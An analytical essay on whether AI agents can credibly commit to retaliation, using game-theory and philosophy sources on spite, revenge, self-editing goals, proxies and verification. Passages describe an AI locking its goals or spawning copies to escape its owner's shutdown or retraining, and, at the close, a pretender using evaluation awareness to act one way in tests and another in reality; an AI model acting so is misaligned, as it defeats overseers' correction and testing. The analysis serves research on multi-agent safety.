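The spiteful agents in the externality game put the same weight on everyone's payoff, while some of Chassang's farms read another farm's constitution before deciding whether to trade. Such spite is blunt, meaning that an agent ranks outcomes the same way whoever the other agent is. Agent A's taste for revenge in the raid is also blunt, because A wants to strike back at whoever raids it. A conditional program responds to its opponents' code, so it can treat two opponents differently even if both make the same move. If a blunt motive worked equally well, a developer could install one motive instead of writing rules for each kind of opponent. To compare the two fairly, we can assume that all agents see each other perfectly.

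### The secret handshake

Suppose agents meet in pairs and each chooses left or right. Two agents that choose left get 1 each, two that choose right get 2 each, and two that choose differently get 0. If everyone chooses left, a newcomer that chooses right gets 0, so the population stays at the worse outcome.

Arthur Robson described a newcomer that escapes this trap in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). The newcomer carries a signal that doesn't reduce its payoff and that the others ignore, and it chooses right only with agents that also carry the signal. If newcomers make up a share e of the population, they average a payoff of 1 + e while everyone else averages 1, so they spread. Robson called the signal a secret handshake.

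A secret handshake can also bring cooperation to a population of defectors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between the two programmers, mutual cooperation gives 3 each and mutual defection gives 1, so agents that cooperate only after a handshake average 1 + 2e when they make up a share e of the population. Wiseman and Yilankaya found in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* that such agents can invade even if signaling reduces their payoff. But Robson showed that the improvement is temporary if each pair meets only once. An impostor that gives the handshake and then defects gets 4 from every cooperator it meets.

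### Why blunt motives let newcomers in

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) showed that the handshake doesn't have to be secret if agents care only about outcomes. In their model, any preferences over outcomes can evolve, and when agents can see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes survive. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that this rules out the mildly spiteful population (weight −1/3) in the externality game.

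Two such spiteful agents choose 4.5 each and get 13.5 each, although both would get 18 if they chose 3. A few newcomers that are indifferent between all outcomes can take over this population. No choice goes against an indifferent agent's preferences, so newcomers can choose 4.5 with a spiteful agent and 3 with each other. The spiteful agent sees exactly what it is facing, but 4.5 is still its best reply to 4.5, and its motive gives it no reason to treat a newcomer differently. If newcomers make up a share e of the population, they average 13.5 + 4.5e and the spiteful agents average 13.5, so the newcomers' share grows until they take over.

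An indifferent agent's motives don't make it choose so well. Under the theory, a population is unstable if newcomers do better in even one of the possible equilibria. To get this conduct reliably, a developer would have to write a rule about whom the agent is facing, which would be a conditional program.

Unlike these games, the raid gives its two sides different roles. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) extends the argument to players drawn from separate populations. If agents can nearly always see each other's preferences, newcomers can upset an outcome whenever another would be better for both sides. They could end a feud in which A gets 3 and B gets −2. They couldn't end unresisted raids this way, because peace would leave A 4 better off and B 4 worse off.

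Blunt motives do better at defending an outcome that is already efficient. Heller and Mohlin construct an agent that wants to punish an opponent for any move except the efficient one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperates with its own kind, earning 3, and defects against anyone it sees is about to defect, who then gets 1. A newcomer whose intentions are visible cannot earn more than 3, but one that hides them could get 4. Cooperation is therefore stable only if having the ability to deceive lowers an agent's payoff enough. Successful deception gains 1, so for an agent that fools its opponents half the time, the reduction must be at least 0.5. If it is smaller, no population is stable, and Heller and Mohlin conjecture that naive cooperation would alternate forever with sophistication that lowers payoffs.

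### Spite reserved for outsiders

Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, kept the model of Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya almost intact but let an agent's preferences depend on the type of agent it faces. Efficiency is then no longer necessary for stability. Their analysis centres on a "fully discriminating" type, which has one set of preferences towards its own kind and wants to minimise the material payoff of everyone else.

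Suppose that a population of this type plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and that each agent cooperates half the time with its own kind. This can happen if each agent prefers, when it meets its own kind, to do the opposite of what the other does, and the strengths of these preferences balance at one half. The agents then average 2, when they could get 3 by always cooperating. Newcomers that cooperate with each other would have invaded a blunt population, but these incumbents recognise them and defect, so a newcomer gets at most 1 from meeting an incumbent. If newcomers make up a share e of the population, they average at most 1 + 2e, while incumbents average at least 2 − e. The newcomers therefore lose ground as long as e is less than a third.

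The incumbents lose little by being spiteful while newcomers are rare, because they seldom meet one. They only need to do enough harm to leave newcomers with less than they get themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they don't need to know what type a newcomer is, as long as they know that it isn't one of their own.

Herold and Kuzmics prove that this works in every symmetric two-player game with finitely many moves. Any symmetric outcome that gives the players more than their minmax value can persist, provided they recognise each other's types often enough. This includes some very poor outcomes. A population whose members cooperate only one time in ten averages 1.2, barely above the minmax value of 1, and it can still keep out a small group of cooperators. But the worse the outcome, the fewer newcomers it takes to overturn it. By the same arithmetic as before, this population is safe only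 while newcomers make up less than about 9%.

Blunt types are also vulnerable to gradual drift. Suppose that everyone in a population has a blunt disposition, cooperates and gets 3. Look-alikes could replace some of these agents. They treat everyone in the population the same way, but would also cooperate unconditionally with one further type that doesn't exist yet. The look-alikes also get 3, so nothing stops them from accumulating. If the favoured type then appears, it can defect against all of them and get 4. Herold and Kuzmics show that this drift can undermine blunt preferences in any game where a player could get more than the efficient payoff by exploiting the other. A fully discriminating population would have treated the look-alikes as outsiders from the start.

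### The same punishment in two forms

This result closely resembles the commitment folk theorem for conditional programs, which Herold and Kuzmics say inspired their definition of preferences. In both, an agent keeps to the agreed conduct with agents that have the right program or disposition, and holds all others to the minmax value. Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with its own copy, behaves just like a discriminating type whose members cooperate with each other. A motive that can depend on the opponent's type can therefore do what a punishing program does, including supporting the same bad equilibria.

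The fully discriminating type is spiteful rather than vengeful, because a newcomer doesn't have to do anything wrong to provoke it. But a taste for revenge can be targeted as well. In the raid, suppose that A wants revenge only on raiders that its threat could have deterred. It punishes the cautious raider, which first works out how A would respond, but not a B that would have raided in any case. A conditional program can contain the same exception. With A's payoff in goods first, the outcomes are:

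| | B is a cautious raider | B always raids |
|---|---|---|
| A wants revenge on any raider | 10, 0 | 3, −2 |
| A wants revenge only on raiders it could have deterred | 10, 0 | 6, 4 |
| A's program makes the same exception | 10, 0 | 6, 4 |

The targeted motive and the program give identical results. Both save A from a pointless fight with a constant raider, but they also give B's owner a reason to submit one, because a constant raider gets 4 and a cautious B gets 0. The blunt A gives B's owner no such reason. So the ability to discriminate helps only if A discriminates in the right way, and a simple rule of punishing every raider may be hard to improve on.

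Spite towards outsiders is also much less effective if outsiders can avoid the incumbents. Herold and Kuzmics pair agents at random, so newcomers can't do this. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, let agents choose their partners, and call a set of pairings stable if no two agents would both rather pair with each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, newcomers that prefer to pair with each other do so and get 3, while the incumbents get 2 from each other and have nobody to punish. More generally, Wang and Wu find that a type is at a disadvantage if the arrangement its members like best among themselves is materially inefficient.

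One type that prevails in their model cares only about dealings with its own kind, where it maximises the pair's total payoff. It keeps its advantage even when agents can't observe each other's types directly and must rely on public labels. These agents protect themselves by leaving, without harming anyone. Traders can do that, but the owner of goods that someone else wants to take can't, so the result weakens the case for spite in markets more than the case for revenge in the raid.

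### Opponents that won't adapt

A blunt motive like spite works by changing what the other agent does, so an opponent that never changes its conduct is immune to it. Such an opponent can also turn the tables, because an agent that always makes its best reply will adapt to whatever the other has fixed. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore added fixed-action strategies to the externality game. A fixed-action agent chooses the same number whomever it meets, and everyone knows which number. The agent named on the left gets:

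| | Against a selfish agent that adapts | Against a mildly spiteful agent that adapts | Against an agent fixed at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, adapts | 16 | 12.96 | 16 |
| Mildly spiteful, adapts | 17.28 | 13.5 | 15.56 |
| Fixed at 4 | 16 | 13.33 | 16 |
| Fixed at 4.5 | 16.88 | 13.5 | 15.75 |
| Fixed at 6 | 18 | 12 | 12 |

The selfish agent that adapts is the easiest to exploit. An opponent fixed at 6 gets 18 and leaves the selfish agent with 9. A mildly spiteful agent is much harder to exploit, since no opponent can get more than 13.5 against it.

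Mild spite is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in this game without fixed actions, but no strategy is evolutionarily stable once they are available. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if rare newcomers always do worse than it does, either immediately or, after tying at first, once they start meeting each other. With fixed actions, a strategy can be at most neutrally stable, which means that some newcomers can tie with it throughout.

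In a population of agents that always choose 4, no agent can get more than 16, because 4 is the best reply to 4. But a selfish agent that adapts also chooses 4, so it does as well as the others and can establish itself in the population.

Agents in a mildly spiteful population respond to an agent with a fixed number as they would to an adaptive agent that chose the same number. Their weight of −1/3 is the best weight against its own kind, so no agent with a fixed number can get more than 13.5 against them. But an agent fixed at 4.5 gets 13.5 against everyone in this population, and they get 13.5 against it, so selection can't remove it. If such agents drift up to about half of the population, selfish newcomers that adapt start to do better than the incumbents, because they get 14.06 against each agent fixed at 4.5.

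The same reasoning applies to altruism in games with a positive k. It shows only that selection no longer singles out either motive, not that either would disappear.

An opponent can exploit a taste for revenge in a similar way. Suppose A values revenge at 5 and loses 3 by retaliating, so it normally retaliates. B then visibly binds itself to answer any retaliation with a further blow that takes another 2.5 from A. Retaliating is now worth 5.5 to A and yielding is worth 6, so A yields and B keeps the 4. A program that retaliates against every raid would still retaliate. It would deter B if B saw it before binding itself, but otherwise the two could end up in a longer fight. A stronger taste for revenge would also defeat the counter-threat, but if it were worth more than 7, A would prefer being raided to being left alone whenever B had made no such threat.

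### One motive or a rule for every game

DiGiovanni and colleagues also offer the best defense of general motives, which is that having a separate rule for every situation takes a lot of work. In a single game, though, motives take more work than fixed actions, because an agent with a motive has to work out its best reply to each opponent and a fixed-action agent doesn't. If this extra work lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, the selfish equilibrium action, 4 in the example, is the only evolutionarily stable strategy.

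The balance changes when agents play many games, because a fixed-action agent needs a suitable number for each. In the simulations that mixed games with k = 0.5 and k = −0.5, DiGiovanni and colleagues penalized agents 0.00001 for working out replies and much more for each separate number they used. A penalty of 0.0015 per number was enough to make every population they tested settle on a single weight.

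They concede that this ratio between the charges might look unrealistically large. But the charge per number is small relative to the payoffs. In the simulation, a selfish pair gets 0.16 each in the game with negative k and 0.44 each in the other. The average payoff in an even mixture of the two games is therefore 0.30, and the charge of 0.0015 per number is about half a percent of that.

General motives didn't always win. When the two games were nearly identical, one fixed number worked for both. When one game was very rare, a motive that could handle it wasn't worth having. The motive that did emerge could also be a poor fit for many of the games the agents played. In a mixture of games with k = −0.75 (strong conflict) and k = 0.05 (mild cooperation), populations became spiteful even when the strong-conflict games were a small minority, and the spite hardly grew once these games made up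 more than about a tenth of the total. Agents that mostly play mildly cooperative games could therefore be spiteful in them because of the few high-conflict games they also play.

Penalties for complexity also weaken the secret handshake. An agent that plays one way with strangers and another with its own kind needs a more complicated strategy than an agent with a single motive. In the mildly spiteful population, the handshake brings newcomers an average gain of only 4.5e, where e is their share of the population. If the added complexity lowers their payoff by 0.01, they do worse than the incumbents until they make up more than about 0.2% of the population. An inefficient population may therefore survive because the complexity penalty exceeds the handshake's gain while newcomers are rare. However, if a developer releases thousands of copies at once, the newcomers don't start out rare.

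Elaborate systems of punishment face the same problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues discuss "moralistic" strategies, which, like Chassang's norm enforcers, also punish anyone who fails to punish. In theory, these strategies can sustain almost any behaviour, but they require an agent to recognise what counts as compliance and punishment in each game. If complying is only slightly better than being punished, an agent could do better with a simpler strategy that accepts the punishment and avoids the effort of enforcement.

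### What cheap computation changes

For software agents, working out a reply or reading another agent's code may take very little effort compared with the stakes. In the model, this favours motives at least as much as conditional programs. Easier computation reduces the effort of working out a best reply, which an agent with a general motive must do each time. It doesn't by itself reduce the effort each separate rule requires, which includes learning the right response to a situation and recognising when that situation has arisen.

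A developer can write or train a rule once and copy it to a million agents, so rules for common situations take almost no work per agent. Rules are therefore likely to work better than a motive in routine dealings, such as standard contracts between companies' purchasing agents. In unfamiliar situations, nobody has written a rule yet, but an agent with a motive can still work out what to do.

Training may also favour general motives. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that developers often penalise complex strategies in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. They add that other researchers have argued that neural networks are biased towards simple functions. They suggest that agents trained together might therefore develop altruistic or spiteful preferences, depending on the mix of games they play. They didn't test this on trained networks.

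Even if general motives win, vindictive ones might not. The simulations included neither revenge nor programs that read the opponent, and the motive that won in the even mixture was altruism. A general motive also doesn't have to be blunt. Herold and Kuzmics extend their result to agents that play many different games, and find that a single discriminating type can keep outsiders at a disadvantage in all of them, as long as its members get more than the minmax value on average. "Honour the custom with your own kind and minimise everyone else's payoff" is a short instruction, and abundant computing power would make it easier to carry out in an unfamiliar game.

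An agent that can compute easily has another option, which neither model includes. It could care only about its own material payoff and write a new conditional program for each encounter, with whatever threat or promise would serve it best. It would then need neither a stored set of rules nor a desire for revenge. But like any conditional program, each program would deter B only if the agent could not undo it after a raid.

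## Whether an agent that can rewrite itself can bind itself

If agent A can give itself a taste for revenge, A may also be able to remove that taste. Suppose A raises the value it puts on revenge from 0 to 5 before it meets B, and B raids anyway. A could then set the value back to 0, yield, and keep 6 instead of 3. If B expects this, the new taste doesn't deter B, and A gains nothing by acquiring it.

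MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, calls this the "reversion problem". He finds it in philosophical theories on which people should adopt whatever disposition best serves their aims, and then act on it. A disposition to retaliate serves A's aims while B is deciding whether to raid, but after the raid a disposition to yield serves them better, so on these theories A should switch.

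### Why a vindictive agent would keep its motive

MacIntosh argues that an agent must change what it wants, not just how it is disposed to act, in order to bind itself. If A values revenge at 5, then after a raid it can retaliate, which is worth 8 to it, or delete its desire for revenge and yield, which leaves it with 6. A judges the deletion by its current desires, so it keeps the desire for revenge and retaliates. Merely resolving to retaliate would not give it this reason to follow through.

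This works only if the new desires govern all of A's decisions, including those about its own code. If a separate part of A edits its goals and still cares only about goods, that part will remove the new desires as soon as B has raided.

MacIntosh allows an agent to go back on its commitment in only two cases, if it learns that the other side was never open to influence or if a further change of values would serve its new values better. The second exception lets B profit from its raid. After the raid, B can offer to return goods worth slightly more than 2 if A deletes its taste for revenge. A accepts because it would end up with slightly more than 8 in goods, which is better than the 8 it expects from retaliating, and B keeps nearly 2.

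An agent that can visibly delete its motive for revenge can offer to do so in exchange for getting some of its goods back. People can't easily make this deal, because an angry person who got some of his goods back would still be angry, and B would have little reason to trust his promise not to strike.

If B can dictate the terms, A's taste for revenge must be worth about 7 to make raiding unprofitable, because B can settle a weaker one by returning less than the 4 it took. If A and B evenly split the gains from settling, a taste worth 5 is just enough. A taste worth slightly more than 3 protects A poorly once A can trade it away, though it seemed ideal when A could not.

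### Giving up the power to edit

A could prevent such deals by locking its goals. Fulghieri and Nagarajan (1992), in *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, contrast contracts, which the parties can cancel whenever that suits them both, with capital investments, which a firm can't easily undo. Locking its goals would commit A in the way an investment commits a firm, provided that nobody could unlock them.

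However, locking A's own code may not be enough, because A could start a copy without the taste for revenge and hand it control of the goods. To bind itself fully, A has to give up control over whether the retaliation happens.

A's owner is the person most likely to intervene. The owner never acquired a taste for revenge, so after a raid the owner still prefers a payoff of 6 to one of 3. B stays at home only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above two thirds, so A's threat fails if B thinks the owner has more than a one-third chance of stopping it. Shutting A down can prevent a strike that is about to happen, while retraining takes longer, so it mainly weakens threats that A would carry out slowly or later. An overseer's ability to correct an AI makes its threats less credible, unless B expects the overseer to approve of the retaliation or to act too late.

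This gives owners a reason to give up control, but control also protects others. If A demands tribute from B and threatens to attack if B refuses, B can refuse more safely when it expects a human to stop the attack. An owner could in principle allow retaliation against raiders and forbid extortion. For this to deter B from raiding, B would have to believe that the owner would let A lose a further 3 to retaliate after a raid. That belief is most plausible if the owner is vindictive too.

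### Proxies that can be bought off

Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) lists three kinds of "retaliation-agent" to which a defender can pass control: people known to be eager to punish the offence, machines programmed to retaliate, and the defender's own future self, altered to be willing to strike. Defenders can hand the decision to a person or a machine without changing themselves, and this can deter a raid if potential raiders see it. But the defender and the proxy may both want to change their arrangement afterwards.

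Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, set out how the value of such an arrangement depends on what others can see and what the parties can change. Suppose A hires a guard who cares only about money, under a contract that rewards the guard for striking back after a raid. Their reasoning then gives these results:

| Contract between A and the guard | Possible outcomes |
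|---|---|
| B can see it, and nobody can change it | Peace |
| B can't see it, and nobody can change it | Peace, or a raid without resistance |
| A and the guard can freely change it after a raid | A raid without resistance |

When B can't see the contract, its choice depends on whether it believes A has bound the guard. If it does, it stays at home, and A loses nothing by having bound the guard. If it doesn't, it raids, and A has no reason to sign a contract that would only make it strike back. When A and the guard can change the contract, they can both gain by cancelling it after a raid, because retaliation would reduce their combined payoff by 3. B foresees this, whether or not it saw the original contract.

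In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) found that hidden contracts generally leave a game's Nash equilibria unchanged if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems between an employer and an agent, and if the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions typically fail. When they do, terms meant only to motivate the agent or share risk can also commit it to a course of action. For example, an owner might reward a guard for each raider it punishes, simply to keep it alert, and also give it a reason to strike.

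Contracts that the parties can change may still work if one of them doesn't know what has happened. Gerratana and Koçkesen illustrate this with an ultimatum game. The proposer can make a low offer, worth 1 to the responder, or a high one, worth 3, and rejecting either leaves the responder with nothing. Beforehand, the responder signs a contract to pay a third party a fee if she accepts an offer, and 1 less if she rejects it. She then does equally well by accepting or rejecting a low offer, so she is willing to reject it. The proposer therefore makes the high offer.

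Suppose the proposer made the low offer anyway. The responder and the third party could then both gain by agreeing on a fee between the two amounts and having her accept the offer. But the third party can't see the offer, so when she asks for a lower fee, he suspects that the offer was high and that she just wants to pay less. He therefore refuses, and the contract stays in force.

This method barely works in the raid, because attacking B reduces A's payoff by 3 whether or not B has raided. If the third party can't observe the raid, the contract can't mention it, and any penalty large enough to make A retaliate is also large enough to make A willing to attack a peaceful B. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, the responder gives up more by rejecting a high offer than a low one, so a penalty can be large enough to make the responder reject low offers but not high ones.

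Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. If the firm and its workers have the same information, the contract is useless, because they will revise it once the competitor has entered. If one of them has private information, the firm can sometimes remain committed to producing more than would otherwise be sensible. If A and its proxy were AI agents that read each other's code and records, they would have less private information, so the transparency that lets B see a threat could also help them cancel it.

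An agent might also bind itself by splitting the decision among several proxies. Corts and Neher's *Credible Delegation* (2003) shows that delegation to firms can remain a credible commitment, even when contracts are hidden or open to revision, if and only if there are several agent firms with separate owners. Each firm has to consider that the others' contracts might change, which limits the contracts it will accept. But the arrangement can make behaviour more or less aggressive, depending on how the firms compete.

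Even a guard that really wants revenge can be bought off, because both A and B can pay it. If A contributes the 3 it would save, B only has to cover the rest of what revenge is worth to the guard. Raiding stops being profitable when the guard values revenge at more than 7, the same threshold as when A sells its own taste for revenge.

A self-executing contract removes the guard. A could deposit a bond of 3.5 that it loses if it doesn't strike back after a raid. If a third party receives the lost bond, that party would rather have A yield, and could agree to return most of the money. A might end with 5 and the third party with 1, whereas retaliation would have given them 3 and 0. If the contract destroys the bond instead, A has nobody to bargain with. The threat then depends on the system that runs the contract, and anyone who controls that system can still intervene.

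### A machine for nuclear retaliation

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was a proxy meant to act for leaders who might be dead. By most accounts, leaders would activate it during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the system lost contact with the high command, authority to launch passed to a small crew of officers in a bunker. The leaders could not call off retaliation if they were dead, but the officers still could, so the system was not fully automatic.

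Perimeter could not have deterred an American president who had never heard of it. The Soviet government kept it secret, and the outside world learned of it only in the 1990s. In the raid, a hidden readiness to strike back leaves A with 3.

Secrecy had some use, since an enemy who knew how Perimeter worked might have found a way to disable it. Some accounts also suggest that the system was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning if they knew that retaliation was guaranteed. If so, it could serve that purpose without the enemy knowing about it. An AI agent with a vengeful proxy would face the same tradeoff, because the details it revealed to deter others could also help them disable the proxy.

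### Whether carrying out a failed threat can be rational

If A can edit itself, what it does after a raid may depend on what it considers rational. Kavka describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because its enemy would probably discover a bluff. Retaliating would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy humanity.

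Kavka draws three paradoxical conclusions. It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. A rational and morally good agent can't form that intention, because it recognises conclusive reasons against the act. Such an agent may therefore be right to corrupt itself, for example through re-education that makes it care more about retribution than about innocent lives. A nation that was already vengeful might be wrong to reform. Kavka compares self-corruption to a lazy student enrolling at a fine college in the hope of picking up classmates' habits, but an AI might only need to edit its goals.

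The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it was rational to form the intention to retaliate, it was also rational to retaliate, even after deterrence had failed. In his view, the agent would still check its original reasoning, and would not have to retaliate if it had misjudged the chance that deterrence would work.

A decade later Gauthier withdrew part of this defence. *Assure and Threaten* (1994) contrasts threats with assurances. A farmer who is about to move away promises to help with a neighbour's harvest if the neighbour first helps with his. Keeping the promise brings him no further benefit, but he still does better than if he had made no promise and harvested alone. An agent that carries out a failed threat does worse than if it had never made the threat. In the raid, A would end with 3 instead of 6. Gauthier concluded that carrying out such a threat is irrational, and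 that a rational agent therefore can't sincerely make it.

Gauthier made an exception for threats that belong to a wider policy. Suppose A expects ten raiders over its lifetime, and a policy of retaliation deters eight of them. A saves 32 and loses 6, so it is still better off with the policy after carrying out two failed threats. The exception doesn't cover an "apocalyptic" threat. Suppose A would lose 1,000 by retaliating, the threat fails only once in a thousand encounters, and A expects 100 encounters. The policy's expected gain is about 300. But if the threat ever fails, A will lose more by carrying it out than the 400 or so that the whole policy could have saved. On his later view, A can't rationally carry out the threat, so A can't sincerely adopt it either.

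MacIntosh objects that an agent that can't threaten will be attacked, so this view protects it from an unlikely disaster by exposing it to a near-certain one. He also argues that the view is contradictory. It implies that an agent should have itself brainwashed into wanting revenge if it can, because it would benefit, but also that it must not have the intention the brainwashing would produce. MacIntosh avoids the contradiction by holding that it is rational for the agent to change its desires, so that retaliating satisfies the desires it has at the time.

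Parfit accepts that a useful disposition can lead to irrational acts. In an example adapted from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats won't work on him. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replies that such acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows its effects. In that case burning the manuscripts achieves nothing, so it is irrational even though taking the drug was rational.

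In deterrence, too, A's disposition to retaliate deters B, and the retaliation itself is an unwelcome side effect. Parfit also argues that it is irrational to keep a disposition that has become disastrous if one can lose it. This applies to his threat-ignorer on the desert island once the rescue party has landed.

B only needs to know what A will do, whether or not philosophers would call it rational. But if A acts on its own judgment of what is rational, the philosophers' dispute affects whether its threat is credible. If A agrees with Parfit and still cares only about its goods, it will delete its vindictive disposition after a raid, but if it has changed its desires as MacIntosh proposes, it will keep the disposition.

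### Retaliating as a policy

An agent might avoid the problem by using a decision rule that doesn't reconsider a threat after it has failed. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson built "moral robots", programs that followed constrained decision rules and could communicate, test one another's principles and copy them. They did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Like Gauthier, he held that rational choice can include moral constraints. The result supports the claim that a constrained agent can outperform an unconstrained one when others can test its principles, but it doesn't settle whether an agent would keep its principle if it could abandon it after the other side has moved.

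Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, addresses that point. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best given its starting beliefs, where a policy is a plan for what to do in every situation it might encounter. It then follows that policy even if it later reaches a situation where another action would benefit it more.

Suppose A initially believes that B is either a cautious raider, which attacks only those who would yield, or, with probability r, a constant raider, which attacks regardless. A policy of yielding leaves A with 6 against either. A policy of retaliating leaves it with 10 against the cautious raider and 3 against the constant one, for an average of 10 − 7r. Retaliating is therefore the better policy when r is below four sevenths, or about 57%. If a raid then occurs, A knows that it is facing a constant raider and that striking back will only lose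 it another 3. It strikes back anyway, without any taste for revenge or change in its goals, because it still judges the policy by its initial beliefs.

An updateless agent has no reason to edit out its threat, because it evaluates the edit as part of the same policy. It is also harder to buy off. The vindictive A, which values revenge at 5, would settle for slightly more than 2 from B. An updateless A would recognize that accepting such offers as a policy encourages raids, and could refuse any settlement that left B with a profit. Like a conditional program, it can also limit retaliation to what deterrence requires.

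An updateless agent can therefore commit itself without being vengeful, but it depends heavily on its starting beliefs. A's policy can respond to new information, but if A's starting beliefs were badly wrong, A may keep following a harmful policy despite evidence against it. Two updateless agents may also start with different beliefs about which of them will give way, and so choose clashing policies, as agents in a commitment race do.

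An updateless rule also does not bind A's owner, who can still shut A down after a raid. And B has to tell an updateless A from one that only claims to be updateless and would reconsider once B had taken the goods.

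## Whether others can verify a disposition to retaliate

As long as nobody raids them, a vindictive A, an updateless A and an A that only pretends to be one of these all behave the same way, so B can't tell them apart by their behavior. This problem is peculiar to deterrents. A merchant who keeps promises to deliver goods builds a record that distinguishes the merchant from a cheat, but a threat that works leaves no such record because its maker never has to carry it out. B would expect ten years without a raid whether A was truly vindictive or a pretender that everyone had believed.

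B could learn more by watching how A responds to someone else's raid. But if A knows that others are watching, it has a reason to strike back even if it is only pretending to be vindictive, because doing so could prevent later raids. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 post, raises the same problem about honesty. If the stakes rise over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. A reader replied that this problem partly corrects itself, because if early honesty is weak evidence, fewer agents will bother to fake it, which makes it stronger evidence.

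### How good a test has to be

A raid is worth 4 − 6p to B on average, where p is the probability that A retaliates, so B stays away only if it thinks p is at least two thirds. If 20% of agents are truly vindictive, the rest pretend to be, and B can't tell them apart, B expects 2.8 from a raid and so raids everyone. The truly vindictive agents then retaliate and end up with 3, while the pretenders don't retaliate and keep 6.

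Suppose next that B has a test that every vindictive agent passes. If 20 out of 100 agents are vindictive and the other 80 are pretenders, the vindictive agents make up at least two thirds of those that pass only if no more than 10 pretenders pass. The test must therefore catch at least 70 of the 80 pretenders, or 87.5%. If only 10% of agents were vindictive, it would have to catch 94.4% of pretenders.

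A harsher threat lowers this standard. If retaliation reduces B's payoff by D instead of 6, a raid is worth 4 − Dp, and B stays away once p reaches 4/D. With 20% of agents truly vindictive, this gives:

| Harm that retaliation does to B | Probability at which B stays away | Pretenders the test must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2/3 | 87.5% |
| 8 | 1/2 | 75% |
| 12 | 1/3 | 50% |
| 20 | 1/5 | none |

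Poor verification therefore gives agents a reason to threaten more harm than they would need to if B could see their motives clearly.

Whether B wants a test depends on whether A has already chosen its motives. Once A's motives are fixed, a perfect test would raise B's average payoff from 2.8 to 3.2, because B would no longer raid the one agent in five that strikes back. But if A hasn't yet chosen, B would rather A believed that no test will take place, because A would then gain nothing by becoming vindictive and B could take 4 from everyone. *Commitment and credibility* makes the general point that both parties to a trade want to verify the agreement, whereas someone who makes a threat may need the target to carry out a burdensome check, which the target may not want to do.

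### When pretending pays

In Heller and Mohlin's model, the ability to deceive evolves together with preferences. A successful deceiver sees the other agent's preferences perfectly and can make it believe anything about what the deceiver will do. When deception fails, or when two agents are equally sophisticated, each sees the other's preferences and they play an equilibrium. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is stable only if the ability to deceive lowers an agent's payoff by at least the average gain from deception.

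This result depends on agents seeing each other's types perfectly unless they are deceived. Heller and Mohlin also consider agents that see each other's types only some of the time. In that case, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is never stable, however great the burden of deceiving. But Heller and Mohlin find that an efficient outcome can remain stable at any level of visibility if it is also a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Peace and an unresisted raid are both efficient Nash equilibria, so this finding doesn't show which to expect.

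An AI agent that can edit its goals can become vindictive instead of pretending to be. Pretending saves it only the 3 it would lose by retaliating when a raid happens anyway. Suppose one raider in ten attacks regardless, and a truly vindictive A deters all the others. A then averages 9.3. A pretender that fools each of the others with probability q averages 6 + 3.6q. Even if pretending takes no effort, it does better only if it fools more than about 92% of them. Pretending is more attractive when deterrence fails more often. If half of all raiders attack regardless, fooling just over 25% of the others is enough.

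Deception can also persist where agents compete over a fixed total. In one stable population Heller and Mohlin describe for rock-paper-scissors, nearly every agent gives up 1 unit of payoff for the ability to fool the few that lack it. All of them average almost 1 less than they would if nobody had the ability. Peace and an unresisted raid also divide a fixed total of 10, so A and B might waste much of it on faking and detecting dispositions.

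### What B could inspect in an AI agent

Several parts of an AI system are open to inspection in principle, but they answer different questions:

| What B checks | What it could learn | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | How the system computes its outputs | What a neural network has learned to do |
| Weights | Exactly which model A has | How that model would respond to a raid |
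| Training records | What the developer rewarded | What the model learned from it, and whether anyone changed it later |
| Proof of which model is running | That the inspected model is making the decisions | Whether something else can overrule it |
| Goals inside the model | Whether A wants revenge | Whether A will keep those goals after the inspection |

Reading the code is enough to verify a disposition to retaliate in the short programs studied in the theory of program equilibrium, because a line such as "if B raids, retaliate" specifies the response. Programs that search for proofs can even prove what another such program will do. But the code of a neural network mostly describes how to combine inputs with the weights, and the same code could run a vengeful model or a placid one. The two models differ in their weights, which are billions of numbers, and B can't expect to find a single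 one that represents a desire for revenge.

*Commitment and credibility* compares verifying an AI's disposition to reading a brain. Researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, yet when the post appeared they still couldn't explain most of what the network does. The post also reports Richard Ngo's suggestion that AIs trained separately may be worse than people at showing each other that they are honest, because people share an evolutionary history. More capable AIs might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to read, especially if they expected to gain from being believed.

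B could run a copy of A in a simulated raid instead of interpreting A's weights. This works only if the copy can't tell that the raid is simulated. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent which others observe only on test inputs can behave as it likes on every other input. They connect this with evaluation awareness, an AI model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A pretender with that ability would strike back in every simulation and yield to a real raid.

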